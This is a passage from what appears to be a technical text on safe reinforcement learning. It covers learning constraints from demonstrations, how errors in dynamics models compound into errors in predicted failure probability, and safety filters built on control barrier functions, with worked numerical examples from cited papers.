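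Forbidding a set $C$ of state-action pairs rules out every trajectory that contains one of them. The likelihood of $N$ independent demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ is then

$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\xi\in\mathcal{D}} e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi), \qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta R(\xi')}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi'),$$

where $\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$ is 1 if the trajectory avoids $C$ and 0 otherwise. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so the most likely $C$ is the one that makes $Z(C)$ smallest without ruling out any demonstration. In other words, it removes as much probability as possible from things the expert was expected to do but didn't.

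Suppose the delivery driver's reward is minus the travel time in minutes, and $\beta = 1$. With no constraints, the model assigns a probability of 88% to the bridge, 11.9% to the ring road and 0.1% to the hill road. Forbidding the bridge raises the ring road's probability to 99.3%, and forbidding the hill road as well raises it to 100%.

As the second step shows, forbidding something the expert never did can't lower the likelihood of the demonstrations, so if any set $C$ is allowed, the best one forbids everything outside them. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one state, action or feature at a time, always the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when the fit barely improves. They judge fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted trajectories are from the demonstrated ones. Forbidding the bridge lowers the divergence by 2.12, and also forbidding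 the hill road lowers it by a further 0.007. With the threshold of 0.1 from their experiments, the algorithm forbids the bridge and leaves the hill road open.

If the hill road is icy, this omission does no harm while the learner drives to the hospital. It becomes dangerous when the learner applies the same constraints to a destination for which the hill road is the fastest route.

The result also depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model describes a much less consistent driver, who would take the hill road 21% of the time if all three roads were open. The same recordings then give improvements of 0.57 and 0.47, and the algorithm forbids both roads. We can't tell from the recordings which value is right, because every $\beta$ fits them perfectly once both roads are forbidden.

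Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found constraints on states, actions and features, but missed a forbidden diagonal move that an agent would rarely have made even if it were allowed. The algorithm inferred more false constraints at lower thresholds and fewer with more demonstrations. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, after first learning a reward function from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but marked only some of its cells and added three spurious ones.

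The maximum-entropy likelihood is exact only for deterministic dynamics. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this approach as one of the most studied for that setting.

### Constraints as a neural network

Checking states one by one is impractical for a robot with continuous states. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of constraints with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose output is close to 1 for permitted state-action pairs and close to 0 for forbidden ones. With $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ as the product over all steps of a trajectory $\tau$, they maximise

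$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\beta r(\tau_i) + \log \zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\big] - \log\int e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Training alternates between two steps. A policy learns to maximise reward under the current constraints, and then the network learns to lower $\zeta_\theta$ where that policy goes and the expert doesn't. A penalty keeps $\zeta_\theta$ near 1 elsewhere, which favours few constraints. Training has to happen in a simulator because the early policies violate the true constraints freely.

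One test used a simulated robot called Ant, whose state has 113 dimensions, with a hidden rule against moving more than 3 units backwards. Both the new method and an adversarial imitation method adapted for comparison matched the expert's performance. When the researchers transferred the learned constraints to a simple point robot and to an Ant with two disabled legs, only the new method's constraints allowed these robots to perform at expert level. With the imitation method's constraints, the robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots trained without constraints, apparently because the constraints forbade too much. For the point robot, the researchers had to retrain the network on position coordinates alone, which relied on their own knowledge of what the two robots had in common.

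### When the expert's reward is unknown

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that the demonstrators are safe and share the same constraints. The demonstrators' rewards can differ and remain unknown, as in traffic, where nobody knows exactly what each driver wants.

Lindner and colleagues prove that *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function that makes the expert's behaviour optimal, can be unsafe. Suppose a fast lane has a reward and a cost of 1, a slow lane has neither, and the budget for expected cost is 0.5. The best permitted policy takes the fast lane half the time. Without a constraint, a reward function makes that mixture optimal only if it gives both lanes the same reward. Always taking the fast lane is then also optimal, but its expected cost is 1, twice the budget.

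Their own construction describes each policy $\pi$ by a vector $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$ of expected discounted feature totals, such as seconds spent tailgating and seconds spent speeding. They assume that every constraint has the form $\phi\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi)\le\xi$, with unknown weights $\phi$ and an unknown budget $\xi$. If a new policy's features are a weighted average of the demonstrators' features, with non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ that sum to 1, then

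$$\phi\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi_i)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\,\xi=\xi.$$

So a policy is safe if its features lie in the *convex hull* of the safe demonstrations, which is the set of all such averages. This holds even if the demonstrators are bad at their tasks.

Suppose one safe driver averages 2 seconds of tailgating and no speeding, and another averages 2 seconds of speeding and no tailgating. Their features are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. A policy at $(1,1)$ is halfway between them, so it is safe. A policy at $(1.5,1.5)$ is outside their convex hull and may be unsafe. For example, if each second adds 1 to the cost and the budget is 2, both drivers are within the budget, but this policy has a cost of 3. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set larger than the hull can be guaranteed safe.

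Even a policy with feature values $(0.5,0.5)$ is outside the hull, although it involves less tailgating and less speeding than $(1,1)$. The construction allows negative weights because a feature might measure something protective, such as time with the headlights on. An engineer who knows from another source that both features are harmful can add this policy to the safe set.

Like any budget on expected cost, this guarantee holds on average, not for every episode. A policy with features $(10,10)$ in one episode out of ten and $(0,0)$ in the rest also averages $(1,1)$.

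The averages also have to be estimated. With $d$ features, $n$ constraints and $k$ demonstrators, Lindner and colleagues require more than

$$\frac{d\,\ln(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

recordings of each demonstrator to keep the excess cost below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For the two drivers and one constraint, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 5\%$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that is about 3,700 recordings each.

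In 10-by-10 gridworlds, the convex-hull method always returned safe policies, while all of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning violated constraints. A baseline that picked the best demonstrated policy for the new task was just as safe under the original dynamics, but it violated the constraints when the researchers changed the dynamics from 20% random moves to none. The hull limits a policy's features, so the new policy can be chosen to meet those limits under the new dynamics.

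In a driving simulator, the researchers inferred constraints from demonstrations of left and right turns and applied them to driving straight. The policies were safe, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances. When the search found no policy inside the hull, the system fell back on a controller that stops before the intersection, so some of the recorded safety came from stopping the car. The search also tries policies outside the hull, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

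### Planning for the worst reward

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, don't try to decide which explanation of the expert is correct. They keep every reward function that is consistent with the demonstrations and plan for the worst one. Rewards are linear in the features, with weights $w$ between $-1$ and 1. If $\mu_E$ is the expert's vector of expected feature totals and the expert is within $\epsilon$ of optimal, the consistent weights are

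$$P_R=\{w : w\cdot\mu_E\ge w\cdot\mu-\epsilon \text{ for every achievable } \mu\},$$

and the agent solves $\max_\mu\min_{w\in P_R} w\cdot\mu$.

One example has two routes. The expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under one reward function and 70 under another. The bottom route earns 90 under both. If the expert can fall short of optimal by up to $\epsilon = 25$, both functions are consistent with its choice, since it loses at most 20. Copying the expert could then earn only 70, so the agent takes the bottom route. If the expert is perfectly optimal, so that $\epsilon = 0$, the only consistent mixtures of the two functions give the top route at least 90, and the bottom route no longer has an advantage.

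In a gridworld test, the expert demonstrated on a 10-by-10 grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then planned on a 50-by-50 grid with a fifth. The demonstrations provide no information about the fifth type, so the worst case gives it a very low weight. The agent avoided it completely, while a baseline that gave it a random weight did not. A second test added a blue and a yellow block with unknown effects to the cart-pole task, in which a cart has to balance a pole. The first expert had seen only the blue block and moved away from it, and the agent trained on those demonstrations avoided both blocks. After a second expert's demonstrations showed that the yellow block was harmless, the agent used more of the track.

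This caution depends on the features, so a new danger that looks like familiar grass gets the same weight as grass. Unknown terrain is also not absolutely prohibited. If every path to a valuable goal crosses it, the best worst-case plan may still cross it.

### Safe demonstrations, unsafe policy

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) shows that a policy learned only from safe demonstrations can be much less safe than the expert's. Apprenticeship learning infers a reward function and looks for a policy whose average features match the expert's. On an 8-by-8 grid where 20% of moves are random, the expert has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe area within 64 steps. The learner was given 10,000 demonstrations that never entered that area, yet its policy had an 82.6% chance of entering it.

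The inferred reward was high at the goal but about the same in the unsafe area as in the cells around it, so it gave the learner no incentive to avoid that area. The demonstrations were also unrepresentative, since ten thousand unselected runs of this expert would have included about 2,500 failures.

Zhou and Li repair the policy with *probabilistic model checking*, which uses a dynamics model to calculate the probability that a policy reaches an unsafe state. If the probability exceeds a limit $p^*$, the checker returns a counterexample, a set of failing trajectories whose combined probability is above the limit. The learner then adjusts the reward to move the policy away from these trajectories while keeping it close to the expert's, and the checker tests the new policy. Given an initial policy that meets the limit, the procedure always ends with a policy that also meets it and matches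 the expert at least as well. On the grid, a limit of 20% gave a policy with a failure probability of 19.0%, and a limit of 5% gave 4.2%.

They repeated the experiment on cart-pole with 2,000 safe demonstrations. A violation meant tilting the pole too far while the cart was too far from the centre.

| Policy | Violation probability in the model | Average steps balanced, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
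| Apprenticeship learning alone | 49.1% | 165 |
| Repaired, limit 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| Repaired, limit 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Repaired, limit 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest policy found | 0.0% | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall near the centre. In a second task, a car had to drive up a hill under speed limits, and with a limit of 20% it could not reach the top in time.

The repair works because the engineer supplies a list of unsafe states and a dynamics model, both of which the demonstrations lacked. For cart-pole, Zhou and Li estimated the model from sampled data, so the percentages in the table are only as accurate as that model.

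### Discriminative barrier functions

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, try to learn the boundary of the safe set without labels for unsafe states and without recordings of the expert's actions. They start from adversarial imitation, in which a discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner gets a reward for behaving in ways that score like the expert's. They require the discriminator's score for a step from $s$ to $s'$ to have the form of a control barrier function condition:

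$$q_h(s,s') = h(s')-h(s)+\alpha(h(s)).$$

Here $h$ should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it may fall. With $\alpha(h)=0.1h$, a step from a state with $h=1$ has a non-negative score if $h$ stays at 0.9 or above. As $h$ approaches zero, the permitted decrease shrinks towards zero as well. Training solves

$$\min_\pi\max_h\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[q_h]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q_h],$$

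with added terms that push $h$ above zero in the expert's states and below zero in the learner's, limit how steeply the score can change, and encourage varied behaviour.

This method treats everything the expert did as safe and everything the learner does as unsafe. The second assumption becomes false as the learner improves, because the learner then visits the same states as the expert, and those states are labelled both safe and unsafe. Vishwakarma and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can suppress safe behaviour if the expert demonstrates only a few of the valid strategies.

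In a simulated maze with a wall that was absent during training, none of the three versions of the method collided across five training seeds. Two of the ordinary imitation methods collided in 20.5% and 12.3% of runs, but the third, AIRL, also had no collisions, so the barrier form was not necessary for avoiding collisions in this test.

The researchers then trained policies in simulation and ran them on a one-tenth-scale car, with five trials in each of four obstacle layouts. The two ordinary methods they tested, neither of which was AIRL, collided in 10 and 6 of their 20 trials and never reached the goal. Neither of the two versions with barrier functions collided. The version that plans ahead with a dynamics model reached the goal 13 times, and the version that uses a learned policy directly reached it once. Zero collisions in 20 independent trials would still be compatible with a collision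 rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

The expert data for the car came from a space without obstacles. During training, the discriminator received the car's position and whether an obstacle occupied the cell beneath it. It could learn to treat occupied cells as bad because the learner drove into them in simulation and the expert never did. Learning about obstacles therefore still required collisions, though only simulated ones.

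Training also doesn't check that every safe state has an action satisfying the barrier condition, so a positive $h$ doesn't guarantee that the car can stay safe. Methods that learn barrier functions with known dynamics can try to prove that such an action always exists.

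## How model error becomes error in predicted safety

Zhou and Li calculated a violation probability of 0.04% for a repaired cart-pole policy. That figure is only as accurate as the dynamics model used to calculate it, and "accurate" can mean at least three things for a model.

- *Bounded error everywhere.* In every state and for every action, the model's prediction of the next step is wrong by at most a stated amount. This includes states that nobody has visited, so data alone can't establish it.
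- *Small error where a given policy goes.* The one-step error is small on average over the states and actions that one particular policy reaches on the real system. Other policies may reach states where the error is large.
- *Calibrated uncertainty.* The model predicts a set of possible next states, and the true next state is in that set. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, require this for every state and action. Weaker definitions require it only with a stated probability.

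A model can be perfectly accurate for the states and actions one policy produces and badly wrong for others. Suppose an engineer fits a model to recordings of a driver who never brakes harder than 3 m/s². In the model, the car's deceleration equals the commanded deceleration up to 8 m/s², but the real car can't exceed 6 m/s². The model has zero error for the driver's policy, but it predicts too short a stopping distance for a policy that brakes fully, as in the earlier example of a wrong $b$.

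A calibrated model can still have large errors. "The maximum deceleration is between 1 and 20 m/s²" is a calibrated statement about this car, but almost useless for parking. If the model gives only a probability of being right, that probability has to cover the whole episode. If each prediction set independently has a 95% chance of containing the true next state, the chance that all of them do over 50 steps is below 8%.

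### The simulation lemma

The standard result on how model error affects predicted reward is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, state it for a fixed policy $\pi$ and a finite horizon:

$$|V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)| \le H^2 e R + nHR.$$

Here $V(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward on the real system and $\hat V(\pi)$ is the same quantity in the model. The other symbols are:

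- $H$, the horizon in steps.
- $R$, the largest reward available in one step. Rewards can't be negative.
- $e$, the one-step error inside a well-modelled region of states and actions. It is a limit on the *variational distance* between the true and predicted distributions of the next state, which is the most that the two can differ in the probability of any event.
- $n$, the probability that the policy leaves the well-modelled region at some point in the episode.

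With $H = 100$, $e = 0.001$ and $n = 0.01$, the bound is $10R + R = 11R$, out of a possible total of about $100R$. So a model that mispredicts one outcome in a thousand can be wrong about the total reward by up to 11% of its range.

The horizon appears squared for the same reason as in the cost bound for behaviour cloning. But the bound overcounts. In a 100-step task, an error at step 90 can affect only ten more rewards, and probability that the model has already misplaced can't be misplaced again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct this by tracking how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap, which is at least $(1-e)^t$ after $t$ steps. If the error is at most 0.001 everywhere, so that $n = 0$, their bound for 100 steps is $4.8R$ instead of $10R$. They also prove that no smaller bound is possible in the discounted case.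 For small errors, then, a better proof lowers the bound only by a factor of about two.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives one version of the lemma for the maximum error and another for the average error on the training data. The second version needs an extra term for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data. The two policies differ when, for example, the engineer has fitted a model to gentle braking and wants to evaluate hard braking.

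### From predicted to true failure probability

Safety requires an upper bound on the failure probability, which we can derive with the same method as for cloning. We compare two runs of the policy from the same starting state, one on the real system and one in the model, and couple their random outcomes so that their states match as often as possible.

1. While the runs are together in the well-modelled region, their next states differ with probability at most $e$.
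2. By the union bound, they separate inside the region with probability at most $He$ over the whole episode.
3. They leave the region together with probability at most $n$. We assume the worst about what happens there.
4. Otherwise the two runs are identical, so the real one fails only if the model's does.

It follows that

$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{failure}) \le P_{\text{model}}(\text{failure}) + He + n.$$

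If the runs leave the region together, $n$ can also be the probability that the model's run leaves it. An engineer can calculate this probability without running the policy on the real system.

Suppose a task lasts 1,000 steps and model error may add at most 0.1% to the failure probability. Then $e$ can be at most one in a million, even if $n$ is zero. An error of one in a thousand, which was tolerable for reward over 100 steps, makes the bound useless here.

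The bound is also close to the best possible. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that the difference in probability for any property of the first $H$ steps is at most $1-(1-e)^H$, and that some systems reach this limit. In the car example, suppose the model omits black ice that causes a fatal skid with probability 0.1% at each step. The predicted failure probability can be zero, while the true probability over 1,000 steps is 63%.

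*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) replaces the factor $H$ with the expected number of steps, up to $H$, before the model's run ends, which is smaller for tasks that usually finish early. If parking has a limit of 1,000 steps but takes 50 on average, an error of 0.0001 adds 0.5 percentage points to the failure probability instead of 10.

For one fixed policy, the model's error only needs to be small in the states that the policy reaches on the real system. Steps 1 and 2 involve only those states, so the average error over them can replace the maximum. But an average as small as one in a million is hard to verify. If the system is deterministic and has finitely many states, an engineer can count wrong predictions. By the $3/n$ rule for failure-free recordings, showing that the error rate is at most one in a million takes about three million independent transitions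 without a wrong prediction. These must all come from states that the policy visits, so the engineer has to run the policy before knowing whether it is safe.

If the outcomes are random, even counting doesn't work. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that sampled transitions aren't enough to calculate the distance between the true and predicted distributions, because each sample shows an outcome and not its probability. Training the model on the log loss instead lowers an upper bound on this distance. But the lowest achievable loss depends on how random the real system is, so a low loss alone doesn't give a value for $e$.

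### Errors that grow

Variational distance doesn't suit continuous states. If a deterministic model predicts that the car will be 5.000 metres from the wall and it ends up 5.001 metres away, the two distributions don't overlap, so $e = 1$. Random noise helps only a little. Abbeel and Ng show that for Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, two predictions whose means differ by $d$ have a variational distance of at most $d/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$. With 1 cm of noise, a 1 mm error in the mean gives a distance of about 4%. To reduce the distance to one in a million, the predicted mean would have to be accurate to 25 nanometres.

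So for continuous systems we measure error as a distance and ask how it grows. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest one-step error and $d_k$ the distance between the true and predicted states after $k$ steps. The model makes each prediction from its previous one, so an existing error changes the next prediction, and a new error of up to $\varepsilon$ is added. If the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$ when the action is the same, then

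$$d_{k+1} \le L\,d_k + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_k \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}.$$

(For $L = 1$ the bound is $k\varepsilon$.) *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a bound of this form to Asadi and colleagues (2018). With a one-step error of 1 mm, it gives:

| Lipschitz constant $L$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm | 10 mm |
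| 1.0 | 10 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 1.16 m | 138 m |

These are worst cases. Random errors partly cancel, but systematic ones don't. Suppose the car starts braking fully at 20 m/s, and the model uses a deceleration of 8 m/s² when the true value is 6 m/s². After one step of 0.1 seconds, the predicted position is wrong by 1 cm and the predicted speed by 0.2 m/s. After 25 steps, the model predicts that the car has stopped 25 metres from where it began to brake. The real car has travelled 31.25 metres and is still moving at 5 m/s.

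A model with low training error can still drift from the true trajectory over a long prediction. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which presents a learned model for flying quadrotors, explains that the usual training objective rewards accurate one-step predictions from true states, but in a long prediction the model's inputs are its own earlier outputs, which have already drifted. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound on the error in total predicted reward that can grow with the square of the horizon, even if the reward model is accurate at every step.

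### What feedback can correct

The figure of 1.16 metres applies when nothing corrects the error along the way. A controller with feedback measures the true state at each step and steers back towards the plan. Suppose deviations from the plan would grow by 10% per step on their own, but the controller makes them shrink by 20% per step. The effective $L$ is then 0.8, and errors of 1 mm per step never add up to more than $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ mm. In some systems, such as a weight on a damped spring, deviations die out without a controller, so prediction errors stay bounded too.

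Feedback requires accurate measurements and some control effort in reserve. If a car is already braking as hard as it can, its sensors will show within a few steps that it is slowing down too little, but it can't brake any harder. Feedback would have helped only if the car had started braking earlier, with some braking force in reserve. So a small tracking error during normal driving is weak evidence of safety near the edge of the safe set.

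### Why optimisation makes matters worse

So far the policy has been fixed. In practice, a planner uses the model to choose the policy, so it tends to choose policies whose results the model overestimates.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that all have a true failure probability of 5%. The model's estimate for each plan is wrong by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest will typically be about 1.8%. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, but that plan's true failure probability is still 5%. The gap between the estimated and true probabilities grows as the planner considers more plans.

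A learned model's errors are concentrated where data are scarce. The model in the earlier example was fitted to gentle braking. If the reward is for parking quickly, the best plan in that model is to drive fast and brake at 8 m/s² at the last moment, which is the manoeuvre the model gets wrong. The model predicts the cautious plans perfectly, but they look slower, so the planner rejects them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this *model exploitation*. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm provides a theoretical example. It alternates between planning a policy in a model and testing that policy on the real system. With high probability, the model has overestimated the value of every policy that fails the test.

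Lobel and Parr show that the true value of the best policy in the model falls short of the true optimum by at most twice the simulation-lemma error. The factor of two arises because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the truly best one. This result assumes an error bound that holds for every policy, so it doesn't help when the model is accurate only on the states in its training data.

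Ross and Bagnell analyse that case. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the planner chooses, $\pi'$ any policy we want to compare it with, and $J$ the true expected total cost. They prove

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{c_{\hat\pi}+c_{\pi'}}{2}\,K\,\epsilon_{\text{model}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is how far $\hat\pi$ falls short of $\pi'$ in the model, $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the average model error on the training data (twice the variational distance), and $K$ depends on the range of costs and the discount factor. The factor $c$ measures mismatch. It is the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the training data. If the chosen policy spends 5% of its time braking at the limit and the data contain such braking 0.01% of the time, $c_{\hat\pi}$ is at least 500. If the data contain none, it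 is infinite and the bound is useless. Ross and Bagnell show that there are cases in which the bound holds with equality.

We can keep $c_{\pi'}$ small by collecting data from a good driver, but we can't know $c_{\hat\pi}$ before planning. The best way to cover every policy the planner might choose is often to sample all states and actions uniformly, but on a real car that would include driving toward the wall.

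Their remedy extends DAgger from copying actions to learning models. In each round, half of the new data come from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's behaviour, and half from running the latest policy on the real system. The procedure then refits the model to all the data collected so far. The resulting guarantee no longer contains $c_{\hat\pi}$, because any region that a policy exploits soon appears in the training data. Either the procedure finds a good policy, or no model in the chosen class fits the combined data well.

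Ross and Bagnell tested the iterative method on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state. In the hover task, fitting a model once to a fixed kind of data led to good control with only one of three ways of collecting the data, while the iterative method worked with all three. But as with the original DAgger, the guarantee doesn't cover crashes during training. In the hover experiments, they ended a training run whenever the helicopter drifted too far from its target, which they describe as an event it would have to recover from.

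### Looking a short way ahead and assuming the worst

Thomas and colleagues limit both the growth of model errors and their exploitation. To limit growth, they assume that from any *irrecoverable* state, where no sequence of actions can prevent a violation, a violation follows within $H^*$ steps whatever the agent does. The model then has to predict only $H^*$ steps ahead, however long the task is.

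They turn safety into a reward penalty. In their modified problem, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever and receives $-C$ at every step. An unsafe action can earn at most the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps before the penalty starts, and a safe one earns at least the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ forever. Comparing the two gives the penalty needed to make every safe action better than every unsafe one:

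$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is 0.11 if $H^*$ is 10 steps, 1.7 if it is 100, and about 23,000 if it is 1,000.

To deal with exploitation, they use a calibrated model and value each action by the worst next state in its prediction set. The true next state is in the set, so this value is never too high. They prove that if at least one action has a worst-case value at least as high as the value of earning $r_{\min}$ forever, the agent's preferred action is safe. Far from the data, the sets have to be large, so there may be no such action, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

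For the car, $H^*$ depends on speed. At 20 m/s, a car that starts braking slightly too late hits the wall after about 3.3 seconds, or 33 steps of 0.1 seconds. Looking ten steps ahead is enough only at speeds up to 6 m/s.

The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested departs from the theorem in two ways. Its model is a set of neural networks whose predictions aren't proven to contain the true outcome, and it averages over those predictions instead of taking the worst case. They found that averaging worked better, probably because using the worst case was so conservative that it hindered exploration. On four simulated robots, with predictions ten steps long, the algorithm got similar or higher rewards than methods without a model, with a fraction of their safety violations. This is good evidence that short predictions are useful, but since some violations occurred, it doesn't show that the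 guarantee holds in practice.

### Bounding the error between data points

Thomas and colleagues assume a calibrated model. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, instead calculate an error bound for a limited region around the data. If $f$ is the true dynamics and $g$ the learned model, the error at any point in this *trusted domain* is at most

$$\varepsilon = L_{f-g}\,b + e_T.$$

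Here $e_T$ is the largest error on the training points in the domain, $b$ is the greatest distance from any point in the domain to the nearest training point, and $L_{f-g}$ limits how fast the error changes between points. In the paper's one-dimensional example, $0.19 \times 0.36 + 0.12$ gives about 0.19. Because $L_{f-g}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the error rather than of the dynamics, it can be small even for a system that changes quickly, provided that the model captures the change. Larger gaps in the data increase the first term proportionally, so doubling $b$ doubles it.

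The planner may use only states and actions at least $\varepsilon$ inside the boundary of the trusted domain, so it can't exploit model errors outside that domain. At each step, it also checks that from every state the real system may have reached, some permitted control would, according to the model, return the system to the plan in one step. The real system then misses the next planned state by at most $\varepsilon$, so the error doesn't accumulate.

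Knuth and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional system with 70 random pairs of start and goal. The calculated bound was 0.215.

| Planner | Average maximum deviation with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the trusted domain and checks for corrections | 0.099 | 12.84 |
| Makes neither check | 8.75 | 10.39 |

With both checks and feedback, the worst deviation in any run was 0.199, just inside the bound. Without the checks, feedback helped the planner little because the corrections were calculated with a model that was wrong in those places.

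The guarantee requires the true dynamics to be deterministic and the system to have at least as many controls as state variables. The car has two state variables, distance and speed, but only one control, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The method also has to estimate the Lipschitz constants. It samples many pairs of points, records the steepest slope in each batch, and extrapolates to the steepest slope possible, which is strictly valid only as the batches become infinitely large. The guarantee needs three such constants, each with a confidence of 97.5%, so the overall confidence is about 93%. The remaining 7% chance that the guarantee is void is far above a tolerance of 0.1%, though a void guarantee doesn't necessarily mean a crash.

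### Errors in recent world models

Researchers now often call a large learned dynamics model a *world model*. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four world-model designs under controlled conditions. Each model received 10 true steps and then predicted the next 90 from the actions alone. The table gives the mean squared error on four of the tasks. The units differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

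| Task | Recurrent network | Transformer | Diffusion model | Neural differential equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating body | 0.084 | 0.023 | 0.0012 | 0.00000013 |
| Circular motion | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.0012 |
| Spinning body | 342 | 64 | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Pong (Atari) | 1,095 | 546 | 333 | 2,684 |

The model based on a differential equation was the most accurate on these three physical tasks and the least accurate on Pong, where the state can change abruptly. Its error was low in the short term but grew exponentially as the predictions became longer. The errors of the other three models depended less on the horizon. On the spinning task, error fell over time, probably because the body comes to rest, which is again an effect of stability.

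Some design choices slow the growth of model error. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) combines 100 models, where earlier work used about five, and normalises the values inside each network. It proves that the average predicted state's distance from the starting state grows at most linearly with the number of steps. This rules out exponential growth, but a prediction can stay within that limit and still be on the wrong side of the wall. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies for compounding error and concludes that none eliminates it.

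Long predictions can still be useful for training. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compares three world models on robot manipulation by replaying recorded actions. Their predictions look similar at first, but by step 100 one model's are severely corrupted in all three test sequences. Even so, policies trained on longer imagined sequences from the best model performed better within the range tested. A policy can learn from roughly correct predictions, but estimating a failure probability of 0.1% depends on rare outcomes that may hardly affect the average error.

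Li and colleagues trained their models on randomly collected episodes, and neither comparison uses action sequences that a planner chose by exploiting the model. An engineer planning with such a model would also need to know its error on the plans it predicts will do best.

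## Certifying safety with a model and a stated error bound

If an engineer can bound a dynamics model's error, a program called a *safety filter* can check each action before the machine carries it out. The learner proposes an action, and the filter passes it on if the model and error bound together imply that the machine can still stay safe afterwards. Otherwise, the filter substitutes another action, usually the closest one it can certify. The learner can be any algorithm, even an untrained one, because the guarantee comes from the filter alone.

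The filter doesn't have to be good at the task. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, note that finding a safety filter is generally simpler than finding the best policy. They add that the same filter could overrule a student driver.

A filter must check that the next state is in the safe set before it certifies an action. The three main kinds of filter do this by evaluating a formula (barrier filters), looking up a safe set computed in advance (reachability filters), or searching for a safe plan at every step (predictive filters).

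### The barrier condition

A control barrier function $h$ is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, write the dynamics as

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state $x$, $f$ is how the state changes without any control, and $g$ is what each unit of the control $u$ adds. An action is permitted if

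$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x) + \nabla h(x)\cdot g(x)\,u \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The terms mean the following:

- $\nabla h$, the gradient, is how steeply $h$ changes with each state variable.
- $\nabla h\cdot f$ is the rate at which $h$ would change without control.
- $\nabla h\cdot g\,u$ is what the action adds to that rate.
- $\alpha(h)$ is the permitted rate of decrease. It is zero when $h$ is zero and grows with $h$.

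The left side is the total rate of change of $h$. If $\alpha(h) = ch$ for some constant $c$, the condition implies $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-ct}$. So $h$ can approach zero but never become negative, which makes the safe set forward invariant.

Given a proposed action $u_L$, the filter picks the permitted $u$ that minimises $\lVert u - u_L\rVert^2$. The condition is linear in $u$, so this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly enough to repeat at every step.

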